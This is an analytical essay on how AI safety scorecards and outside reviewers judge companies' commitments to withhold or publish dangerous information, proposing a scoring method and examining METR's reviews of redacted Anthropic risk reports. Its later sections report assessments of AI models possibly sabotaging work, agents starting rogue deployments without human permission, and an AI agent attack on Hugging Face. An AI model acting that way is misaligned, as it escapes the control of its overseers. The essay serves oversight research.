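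The AI Safety Index has a domain called "Information Sharing", but its ten indicators mostly reward openness. Companies gain credit, for example, for publishing the standing instructions they give their models and for reporting serious incidents to governments and peers. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Its experts do consider the security promises in companies' safety policies. In an evidence sheet for an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed those promises alongside the European code's requirement for adequate cybersecurity. An expert could therefore reward a promise to protect the weights, but the index has no indicator for a promise not to disclose a cheaper training method.

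SaferAI's criteria are more detailed on security. Companies earn points for describing their protections against theft, and separately for stating how strong those protections must be at each level of danger. G42 scored 90% on the second criterion for requiring, at one level, that even a hostile state would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. OpenAI scored 40% on the first criterion but only 10% on the second, because it declined to say what protections would be sufficient. These criteria mainly reward specificity. Amazon gained credit for naming its encryption standards, which makes its promise easier to check but does not show that the standards would stop a capable spy.

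One of SaferAI's criteria, listed in a scoring sheet that the Future of Life Institute (2025) included in its July 2025 index, mentions dangerous information. Companies earn points for publishing their risk models (their accounts of how an AI system might lead to a disaster) "with potentially dangerous information redacted". Meta scored 90%, OpenAI 75%, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 50%, and xAI 0%. Based on the sheet's weights, the criterion made up about 4% of a company's total score.

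The criterion relies on companies removing the dangerous parts, but it provides no way to tell whether they removed too much or too little. Its effect shows in SaferAI's later paper, where xAI had risen to second place for risk modelling. Stelling and colleagues praised xAI for publishing five concrete steps in using AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and called this the industry's leading practice. A general list of steps may well be harmless, and it lets outsiders check whether xAI is watching for the right things. Still, staff would have to review this kind of document before release under an infohazard rule, and xAI got no credit in the ratings for anything it left out.

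The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first published in 2023, goes furthest in rewarding disclosure. It scores developers on 100 indicators, some covering a model's abilities, risks and uses, and others covering the data and computing power used to build it. A developer that keeps such details private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's hardware and training method, is likely to lose points whether its reason is safety or competition. Because the index is meant to measure transparency, a high score is not a sign of care for someone who wants companies to withhold capability insights.

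If a large company adopted Conjecture's policy in full, with secret projects, short access lists and dismissal for deliberate leaks, it might score slightly higher on items about insider threats. It would probably lose points for transparency if it began to withhold details of how it trained its models. Its scores on most other items would stay the same.

### Whether the raters agree

Only the White House study reports how often its scorers agreed. Two of its authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and gave the same answer for 363 (75.6%). All four authors discussed the other 117 until they agreed. They attributed the disagreements mainly to vague promises, such as "protecting children", and to differences in how much the companies had published.

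They called this level of agreement substantial, but some of it would have happened by chance. Slightly more than half of the final answers were "yes", and two raters guessing at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than guessing and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is about 0.5, assuming each rater answered "yes" about as often as "yes" appears in the final answers. That is respectable for a first attempt at scoring such vague wording, but too low to make much of a one-item difference between two companies, which is all that separates OpenAI from Anthropic.

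SaferAI had one researcher score three of the four sections and another score the section on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but because two people did not score each policy independently, there is no measure of how often a new rater would reach the same result. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company or reader who disagrees can point to the exact passage.

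Readers of the AI Safety Index cannot compare the experts' grades, because the Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, but outsiders cannot tell whether most of the experts graded it higher or one or two graded it much higher. Confidentiality may let experts grade more frankly, particularly if they work with the companies. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without revealing who gave them.

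### Whether ratings change what companies do

The Future of Life Institute hopes its index will create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. This will work only if companies care enough about their grades to change what they do.

The companies have said little in public about their scores, and none seems to have published a detailed reply in any of these editions. Some do fill in the institute's survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so higher participation may show only that companies want an easy point.

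The clearest change after a rating concerns whistleblowing. In a 2025 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute criticised the companies for keeping their whistleblowing policies private. Only OpenAI had published its full policy, apparently under pressure from the press, after journalists revealed that the policy restricted what people could say about the company. By July 2026 Anthropic had published one too. The timing is consistent with the index having had an effect, but this is weak evidence. Anthropic does not appear to have credited the index, and it may have been responding to its own staff, to new laws or to OpenAI's example.

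Meta's improvement is also hard to explain. It rose from sixth to fourth place between the last two editions, and the experts credited it with a more detailed safety policy. But the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published fuller policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Better evidence that grading influences companies would be a company that fixed the items it had scored badly on but not similar problems that nobody had graded.

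While the index was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped more important promises, which were to pause development on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the erosion of the industry's voluntary safety system. One of the index's experts thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety policies everywhere, yet the company still came first. A leading company can apparently weaken an important promise and keep its place if its rivals do the same. Pressure from ratings was not enough to preserve these promises, though it might have prevented something worse.

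Research on an older scorecard suggests that ratings may work indirectly. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how they treat their users' rights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* cites a 2024 study by Kogen, who read the group's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index had helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information that they could use in different ways. If AI scorecards work similarly, their effect will depend partly on whether campaigners can use the information in them. These scorecards offer very little to campaigners who want to know which AI company has the strictest rules on dangerous information.

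## How to compare the stringency of two commitments

A third party could compare commitments on dangerous information by asking the same questions about each one and recording how much each answer limits what the organisation may do. No rater appears to have published a method for this. The dimensions, scales and scores below are a new proposal, except where a source is credited, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

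### Choosing what to score

The rater first has to decide which documents count. SaferAI's original ratings drew on everything a company had published, but Stelling and colleagues later restricted them to formal safety policies. They reasoned that a research paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped, and that counting everything would favor companies that publish a lot. The same restriction makes sense here, because a blog post about how careful the staff are doesn't commit the company to anything.

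The rater then picks one kind of information, such as capability insights, and compares either promises to withhold it or promises to publish it, because adding scores for the two would be meaningless.

### Eight dimensions

Each dimension has a scale from 0 to 4. A text scores 0 if it deals with the matter but leaves the organisation free to do as it likes, and 4 if it leaves it almost no choice.

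| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of information covered | The organisation decides case by case | Part of one kind, such as one type of document | One whole kind, including ideas | Several kinds | Everything the organisation holds, apart from listed exclusions |
| Default (to share or to withhold) | No default | A preference, such as "we aim to publish" | A firm default for clear cases | A firm default for doubtful cases too | A firm default for everything covered, which only a recorded decision can lift |
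| Who decides | Whoever holds the information | Unnamed managers | A named person or post | As 2, but independent people chosen by the organisation can block the decision | As 2, but an outside body that the organisation did not choose can block it |
| Permitted recipients | Anyone the organisation likes | A broad group or a minimum number | A group defined by role or task | Listed people; changes need other people's consent | Listed people; changes need an outside body's consent |
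| Time limits | The organisation ends or extends secrecy at will | It will look at the matter again, without having to reconsider the secrecy | It reconsiders the secrecy at fixed intervals | A set date or event ends the secrecy, with extensions for stated reasons | As 3, but only an outside body can grant an extension |
| Sanctions | None | "Appropriate" action | Stated penalties that managers may waive | Fixed penalties for staff, including leaders | As 3, plus penalties that an outside body imposes on the organisation |
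| Exceptions | For any reason | For listed reasons, but the list is open | For a closed list of broad reasons | For narrow reasons, with a written record | Only where the law requires or an outside body agrees |
| Means of checking | The organisation refuses checks | It checks or reports on itself | Outsiders check its procedures but not single decisions | Outsiders it chose see withheld material and publish findings | Outsiders it did not choose do so on a fixed schedule |

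For example, a company might write: "Our head of research must approve every paper on training methods before publication, and may make exceptions." This covers part of one kind of information (1), since a researcher could still describe a method in conversation. Papers stay unpublished until someone approves them, whether or not they look dangerous (3). The commitment names the post responsible for approval (2) but allows exceptions for any reason (0), and it does not mention recipients, time limits, sanctions or checks.

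A high score for time limits means that the organisation cannot choose how long the secrecy lasts, whether that period is short or long.

### Specificity

Specificity needs its own score. The test is whether an outsider who knew all the facts could tell if the organisation had kept its rule:

- 0: never
- 1: only in extreme cases
- 2: in clear cases, although an important term is open to interpretation
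- 3: in nearly all cases
- 4: in every case, because a number, name, date or list settles the matter.

How strict a commitment is differs from how specific it is. For example, "Any employee may publish a training method after waiting 24 hours" is very specific but hardly restricts anyone, while "Nobody may ever reveal anything dangerous" is strict, but people will disagree about what it forbids.

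A single scale tends to mix strictness with specificity. On the scale Stelling and colleagues used, a policy gets 25% for "partially" addressing a criterion and 50% for "moderately" addressing it, so a company can gain points by describing a weak rule at length. In the method proposed here, the word "may" lowers the strictness score because it leaves the company a choice, and an undefined word such as "sensitive" lowers the specificity score.

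### Silence and zero

If a text does not address a dimension, the rater should write "not stated" instead of 0. Stelling and colleagues gave 0% in such cases, arguing that their criteria were practices companies ought to document in public. That argument is weaker for rules about secrets, since an organisation may have a good reason to keep some of its rules private.

Readers can count a blank as zero if they want to know how far a public promise binds a company, because the company has promised nothing on that point. They have to leave the blank open if they want to know how strict the company's rules really are.

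### Three texts scored

The table applies the method to the internal policy that Leahy and colleagues published at Conjecture, the confidentiality rules that METR described in 2026, and Anthropic's explanation of how it redacts its risk reports, in section 3.5 of version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each cell gives the strictness score, then the specificity score, then words that support them.

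| Dimension | Conjecture, 2022 | METR, 2026 | Anthropic, section 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of information covered | 2, 2: "AGI Capabilities" | 3, 2: "including (but not limited to)" | 1, 4: "public version of our Risk Report" |
| Default | 3, 1 (withhold): "secret by default" | 3, 4 (withhold): "without explicit marking" | 1, 1 (publish): "aim to minimize redactions" |
| Who decides | 3, 2: "strong majority of approval" | Not stated | Not stated |
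| Permitted recipients | 3, 4: "precise list of people" | 2, 3: "researchers directly involved" | Not stated |
| Time limits | 1, 3: "review access documents" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanctions | 3, 2: "immediate dismissal" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exceptions | 3, 4: "explicitly written in the access document" | Not stated | 1, 0: "include but are not limited to" |
| Means of checking | 1, 3: "discussed by all of Conjecture" | 2, 3: "audits at least annually" | 1, 4: "disclose the existence of each redaction" |

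Several of these scores are debatable. Conjecture gets 3 for who decides because outside advisers could stop it from publishing a private project, but they had no say when a secret project became merely private, and Conjecture would have chosen them itself. It gets only 1 for time limits because its quarterly reviews did not require anyone to ask whether a project should still be secret. Its sanctions get only 2 for specificity because they depended so much on the coordinator's view of which leaks were deliberate.

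METR's software block on sharing unmarked documents would earn a 4 for the default if documents were the only way to leak information. People can also leak it in conversation, so 3 seems fairer, though another rater could disagree. METR's four blanks are weak evidence of how strict it is, because it has published only excerpts. For example, it mentions "guidance on edge cases", which may well limit the exceptions.

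Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction shows why specificity and strictness need separate scores. The promise gets 4 for specificity because anyone with both versions of a risk report could check it in an afternoon. It gets only 1 for means of checking because the company is reporting on itself. Anthropic's list of reasons for redaction gets 0 for specificity because the list is explicitly open, so no reason could fall outside it.

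A rater who read the whole policy, not just Section 3.5, would fill in most of the blanks. Anthropic says that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval to each risk report (2 for who decides). At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version (1 for recipients). The company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if an investigation confirms that someone broke the policy (1 for sanctions). About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, which raises the score for means of checking from 1 to 2. Only time limits would remain blank. Raters therefore have to agree in advance whether they are scoring a clause or everything in the document that is relevant to it.

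### Why these three should not be ranked

These texts have different purposes, so Conjecture's higher scores do not make its policy a better version of Anthropic's. Conjecture wanted to keep its own capability insights from spreading. METR protects other organisations' secrets, and if it fails, AI companies may stop giving it access to their models. Anthropic's section limits how much the company may remove from a report meant to inform the public, so a stricter version would mean less secrecy.

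A fair comparison would match rules that serve the same purpose. Anthropic's section could be compared with the redaction clauses in OpenAI's and xAI's safety frameworks, and METR's rules with those of another organisation that tests unreleased models. Conjecture's policy has no obvious counterpart among the large companies, although Anthropic's infohazard review procedure might be one if the company published it.

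### Why a single total misleads

Readers will want to know which commitment is stricter, and the easiest way to answer is to add up the scores. Suppose two policies both limit the sharing of capability insights, and a rater has scored each on five dimensions.

| Policy | Kinds covered | Default | Who decides | Exceptions | Checking | Equal weights | Kinds covered and default count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
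| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 16 |

Policy A keeps nearly everything secret by default, but unnamed managers can make exceptions for almost any reason. Policy B covers less and has firmer procedures. B leads by one point with equal weights, but A leads by three if the kinds of information covered and the default count double. If those two dimensions each have weight w and the others have weight 1, A scores 8w + 3 and B scores 4w + 8. The scores tie when w is 1.25, so a rater who gave those dimensions slightly more weight than that would put A first.

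Even with equal weights, adding up the scores assumes that the steps between levels are the same size. They may not be, because the numbers 0 to 4 only put the levels in order. If the step from 3 to 4 were twice as large as the others, a rater could count the top level as 5, and A would then win by 13 to 12 with the same weights.

Stelling and colleagues gave their four main areas equal weight and set the weights within each area by their judgement of what mattered. They published the weights, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the result. Most readers won't do so, and far more people will see a headline such as "B beats A" than will see the weights behind it.

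A total is less reliable when some scores are blank. METR has scores for only four of the eight dimensions in the table, and they add up to 10 out of a possible 32. If its full policy deals with the other four, its true total could be anything from 10 to 26. Conjecture's total is 19, so METR's could be far below or well above it.

### Better ways to report the result

The simplest alternative is to publish the whole profile, with the wording each score is based on and no total. Readers can then look up the scores they care about. A government deciding which company to trust with a secret might look mainly at recipients and sanctions, and a journalist might look at means of checking. But profiles are harder to summarize in a headline, and a company can quote its best score and ignore the rest.

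Another method is to rank two policies only when one is at least as strict as the other on every dimension and stricter on at least one. No choice of positive weights can reverse such a ranking, but many pairs are left unranked. If all five levels were equally likely and the scores were independent, one policy would be at least as strict as the other on all eight dimensions in only about 3% of pairs. The share should be higher for real policies, since an organisation that is careful about one thing is often careful about others, but many pairs would still be unranked.

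Two versions of the same company's policy can be impossible to rank in this way, because a revision can tighten public disclosure while loosening internal access. In July 2026 Anthropic began to require itself to disclose redactions in its public risk reports. In the same revision, it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and committed only to showing them to at least 200 employees.

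Scoring a policy by its weakest part makes sense for some combinations of parts, because a severe penalty hardly matters if nobody can detect a breach. By this rule, B would beat A by 2 to 1. But the rule ignores every improvement except those to the lowest score, and it works badly with blanks. If the rater counts blanks as zero, METR's and Anthropic's texts both score zero. If the rater skips them, a company can raise its score by deleting its weakest clause.

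A rater could also let one strength make up for a particular weakness. Stelling and colleagues took the higher of two scores for some criteria where companies could reach the same goal in different ways. A company whose own tests were poor could still get full marks by bringing in good outside testers. In an infohazard policy, having an independent person approve each release might similarly reduce the need to inspect the decisions afterwards. The rater should list such substitutions before scoring, to avoid being tempted to find one for a favourite company.

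It is probably best to publish every commitment's full profile of scores, rank one commitment above another only when no choice of weights could reverse their order, and point out any very low score that undermines the rest. Anyone who still needs a total score should also publish how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking.

### Testing whether raters agree

A method is useful only if different people get similar results from it. The scores in the table above are one reading of the texts, and nobody has yet tested whether other readers would give similar scores.

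A proper test would have at least two raters score the same texts independently and record the wording each score is based on. It would help to include someone who favours openness about AI and someone who favours secrecy, since raters who share an opinion may agree because of it rather than because of the texts. The raters would first compare which dimensions each had marked "not stated", because that mark has no value on the scale from 0 to 4.

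For the numerical scores, simple agreement is too crude a measure, because it treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 as no better than one between 0 and 4. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance agreement, takes the size of the gap into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the raters ÷ average gap expected by chance)

Suppose that two raters score five policies on all eight dimensions. Of their 40 pairs of scores, 26 are identical, 10 differ by one level and 4 differ by two. The average gap is (10 × 1 + 4 × 2) ÷ 40, or 0.45 levels. If both raters had used all five levels equally often but at random, the average gap would have been 1.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.45 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.72. Ordinary kappa, which counts every disagreement equally regardless of size, would be 0.56.

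The raters should also calculate the average gap for each dimension separately. If they agree about sanctions but not about defaults, the wording of the levels for defaults probably needs work. They should test the new wording on texts they have not discussed, because otherwise they may remember what they settled on last time. They should publish how closely they agreed before any discussion, as the White House study did, together with the final scores.

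If raters often differ by one level on a dimension, a one-level lead for one commitment on that dimension is best treated as a tie unless every rater independently found the same lead.

### Writing for the score

Once companies know how raters will score them, some will write their policies to score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation. Some of this would be welcome, because a company that appoints a named officer to review research papers just to move from 1 to 2 would still have that officer.

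Other changes would improve only the score. A company might name an officer who never refuses anything, or announce that its policy covers all information and then make large exceptions in an appendix. It might set precise deadlines for trivial decisions to make its text look specific. Raters can catch some of these tricks by reading the whole document and scoring each rule together with its exceptions. They should also check whether the company has deleted a weak clause that appeared in a previous version.

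Test cases would be harder to anticipate. Raters could write short scenarios, keep them private until scoring ends, and ask whether each policy permits the action. For example, a researcher discovers a method that cuts the cost of training models by a third, and wants to tell a friend at another company the next day. Conjecture's policy would forbid this. METR's rules would forbid it if she had learned the method from an AI company in confidence, and section 3.5 of Anthropic's policy does not apply. If a policy scores well on the scales but raters cannot tell what it permits in ordinary situations, its scores are probably too high.

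The raters should write new scenarios for each round and publish the old ones. They should also publish the scales, so that companies can learn from their scores and others can check the raters' work.

### Secrecy towards the public and towards overseers

A company with good reason to hide a capability insight from the public may still be able to show it to someone who checks the company's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic has begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions.

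The terms of such access matter as much as its extent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. A lighter review published two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), reports that Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed it altogether. Anthropic did neither, but a rater scoring stringency should still mark down the veto, because a company that can suppress a review has not committed itself to accepting criticism.

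In a dispute in the British parliament, Anthropic withheld information from an overseer it had not chosen. METR had also written a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the published version was redacted. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, and she accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for the report by 11 December.

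A single score for secrecy would hide the difference between these audiences. A rater could instead score each audience's access separately, from 0 for nothing to 4 for the full document and the right to ask for further evidence. A summary would score 1, a redacted document 2 and the full document 3. If Anthropic had turned its conduct in this case into a written rule, the scores as of 4 December would be:

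| Audience | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Redacted report | 2 |
| METR, which Anthropic chose | Extensive access to internal data | 4 |
| The Commons committee, which Anthropic did not choose | Redacted report | 2 |

A company's refusal to share information with an oversight committee could be reasonable, because the committee's members and staff may have little practice in guarding technical secrets. But a company that keeps information from its overseers should not get the same credit for caution as one that keeps it from competitors, because the refusal also makes the company's other promises harder to check.

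Good access for reviewers does not make up for poor access for the public either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that others cannot inspect. She thinks the study of how AI might escape human control is too new to have settled methods for an auditor to apply. When an accountant approves a company's books, other accountants know roughly which tests the books have passed, but researchers would need to see much of METR's evidence to know whether they agreed with it that a risk is low.

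## Checking conduct against the text

A company can write strict rules and then ignore them. It is hard for outsiders to check whether a company keeps its promises about dangerous information, because much of the evidence is the information it has promised to withhold.

A company can break its commitment by withholding too much or too little. It might cut an embarrassing test result from a report and claim to be protecting public safety, or it might publish a paper that gives away a capability insight. One of its researchers might also describe the insight to a friend. Readers occasionally notice a paper that reveals too much, but they can't judge whether a cut was justified without knowing what the company removed.

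### How to check a secret decision

The usual solution is to show the secret material to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. This is fairly simple for a redacted report. A reviewer compares the public version with the full one and checks whether the company's stated reason applies to each cut. Without repeating the missing passages, she might then report that 18 of the 20 cuts were reasonable and that the other two hid weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

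Withheld research is harder to check, because there is no public version to compare. The company would have to keep a list of the findings it decided not to publish, with its reasons, and let a reviewer examine a sample. Suppose the list has 200 entries and the company withheld ten of them only to avoid embarrassment. A random sample of 30 has an 81% chance of including at least one of the ten. With only two such entries, the chance would fall to 28%. Sampling is therefore better at catching a habit than an isolated abuse, so the reviewer should also read every entry in the most suspicious category, such as unfavourable safety tests. She needs to pick the sample herself and ask staff whether they know of withheld findings missing from the list.

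To check whether a company has revealed too much, a reviewer would need to know its secrets and search its papers, talks and posts for them. That means telling the secrets to more people. If each person is 99% reliable, adding five reviewers to a group of 30 lowers the chance that everyone stays silent from 74% to 70%, by the formula Conjecture used. The search would also miss anything revealed in private conversation.

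### External review under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, contains an unusually detailed public procedure for reviewing redactions in the risk reports the company publishes.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic says it should not use teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Neither a reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those individuals may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

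The reviewers see nearly everything in the report. Anthropic may remove a passage from their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not just because it is sensitive. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, so each may read only part of the report. They receive it within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

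Besides judging the report's evidence and reasoning, the reviewers answer four questions about redactions:

- **Scope:** what sort of material has Anthropic removed, and how much?
- **Justification:** do they agree with the reasons it has given in public?
- **Balance:** do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** do any of the missing passages matter to the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

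The question about materiality is probably the most useful to readers. If a reviewer thinks a safeguard is weaker than Anthropic claims, and her reason is in a passage missing from the published version, she can tell the public that this version makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

All four questions concern whether Anthropic has withheld too much. None directly addresses whether the public report reveals something dangerous, and the reviewers do not look at research papers or at what staff tell people outside the company. A check on an infohazard rule would have to cover all three.

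Reviewers must protect confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size. Anthropic promises not to restrict anything else they publish, including complaints about how it treated them.

This full review is required only when a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can declare that a report meets this description. The trust can also request a review at any time, but that review may be private.

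A report about a less capable model could therefore have many gaps without triggering a compulsory review. Anthropic says it will work towards a practice of comprehensive public review anyway, and calls the arrangement an experiment.

The separate outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers only procedure. The reviewer might check whether Anthropic published its reports on time and disclosed each redaction. The policy states that this review will not focus on substantive outcomes, so a company that followed every step could get a perfect review even if it redacted the wrong passages.

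### What METR learned from unredacted reports

METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports before this procedure existed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not see. METR (2026) later reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

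Reviewers can find mistakes as well as bad redactions. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and, in summarising it, had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

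The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that redactions can change a reader's judgement. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

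METR could tell readers about this without describing the examples. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, though, so they could judge what Anthropic had removed from the public version but not what it had never written down.

Anthropic's right to veto that review also seems to conflict with its promise not to restrict what external reviewers publish. This was probably not a compulsory review, so the promise would not have applied. METR said it had agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators, and that it expected different terms in future.

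### When most of the evidence stays secret

METR had far more access for its next project but could show readers much less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

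Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company following an infohazard rule for capability insights would give this reason, but so would a company guarding its lead. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

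Readers can use such a table to find the gaps, but not to work out how they would have interpreted the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. METR's earlier investigation of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was much more open. Cotra claims that anyone who carefully reads the report on that incident can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR did not publish the prompts it had used.

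The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how a true statement can mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic could have published that phrase without helping any competitor train a model.

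The number matters because Anthropic's models count as highly capable only if the rate of progress has doubled compared with both the expected rate and the fastest earlier rate. AI must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic decides whether its own models are highly capable, so a cautious reading of one number could postpone a compulsory review of its redactions. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its wording for that reason, but it would be safer to let someone else make the decision when the figure is close.

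### A pilot with four companies

METR also tried reviewing several companies at once, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. It assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

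Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. METR also used questionnaires to collect private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly each company was progressing. It wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that could appear in the public report.

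The companies could not veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR promised to mention these cuts only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

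A statement like this works well for readers who only want to know whether to trust the conclusions, but it is less useful for checking whether a company withholds more than it should. For example, a company might have removed fifty harmless but embarrassing details, and if none of them affected METR's view of the risk, the public would not have learned about any of them. Publishing a count of each company's cuts, grouped by reason, would have revealed very little about what was removed.

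A company could also leave at any time before it had approved the use of its private information, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. The public knows that four companies finished, but not whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its draft. This removes the pressure that silence would normally create, because readers can't tell a company that withdrew from one that METR never approached. If companies had to withdraw publicly, readers could ask what they were hiding. The option to leave silently may have persuaded hesitant companies to join, which was perhaps a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, but it should become harder to justify as reviews become routine.

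METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so its report is of little use for judging which company best keeps its commitments.

### The reviewer's need for goodwill

METR said openly that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and its decisions about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful reviewer might do the same for purely editorial reasons, so a reader cannot tell how much the wish to stay on good terms mattered. METR stands by its conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR warned again, in its November assessment, that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

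Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR, which had not yet reached a conclusion, disclosed the change. An infohazard review could fail in the same way if a company let an auditor see its redacted reports and then withdrew access to its list of withheld papers.

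Reviewers' personal ties are another problem. One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Responsible Scaling Policy bar reviewers from having family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic's staff, but do not mention job negotiations or friendship.

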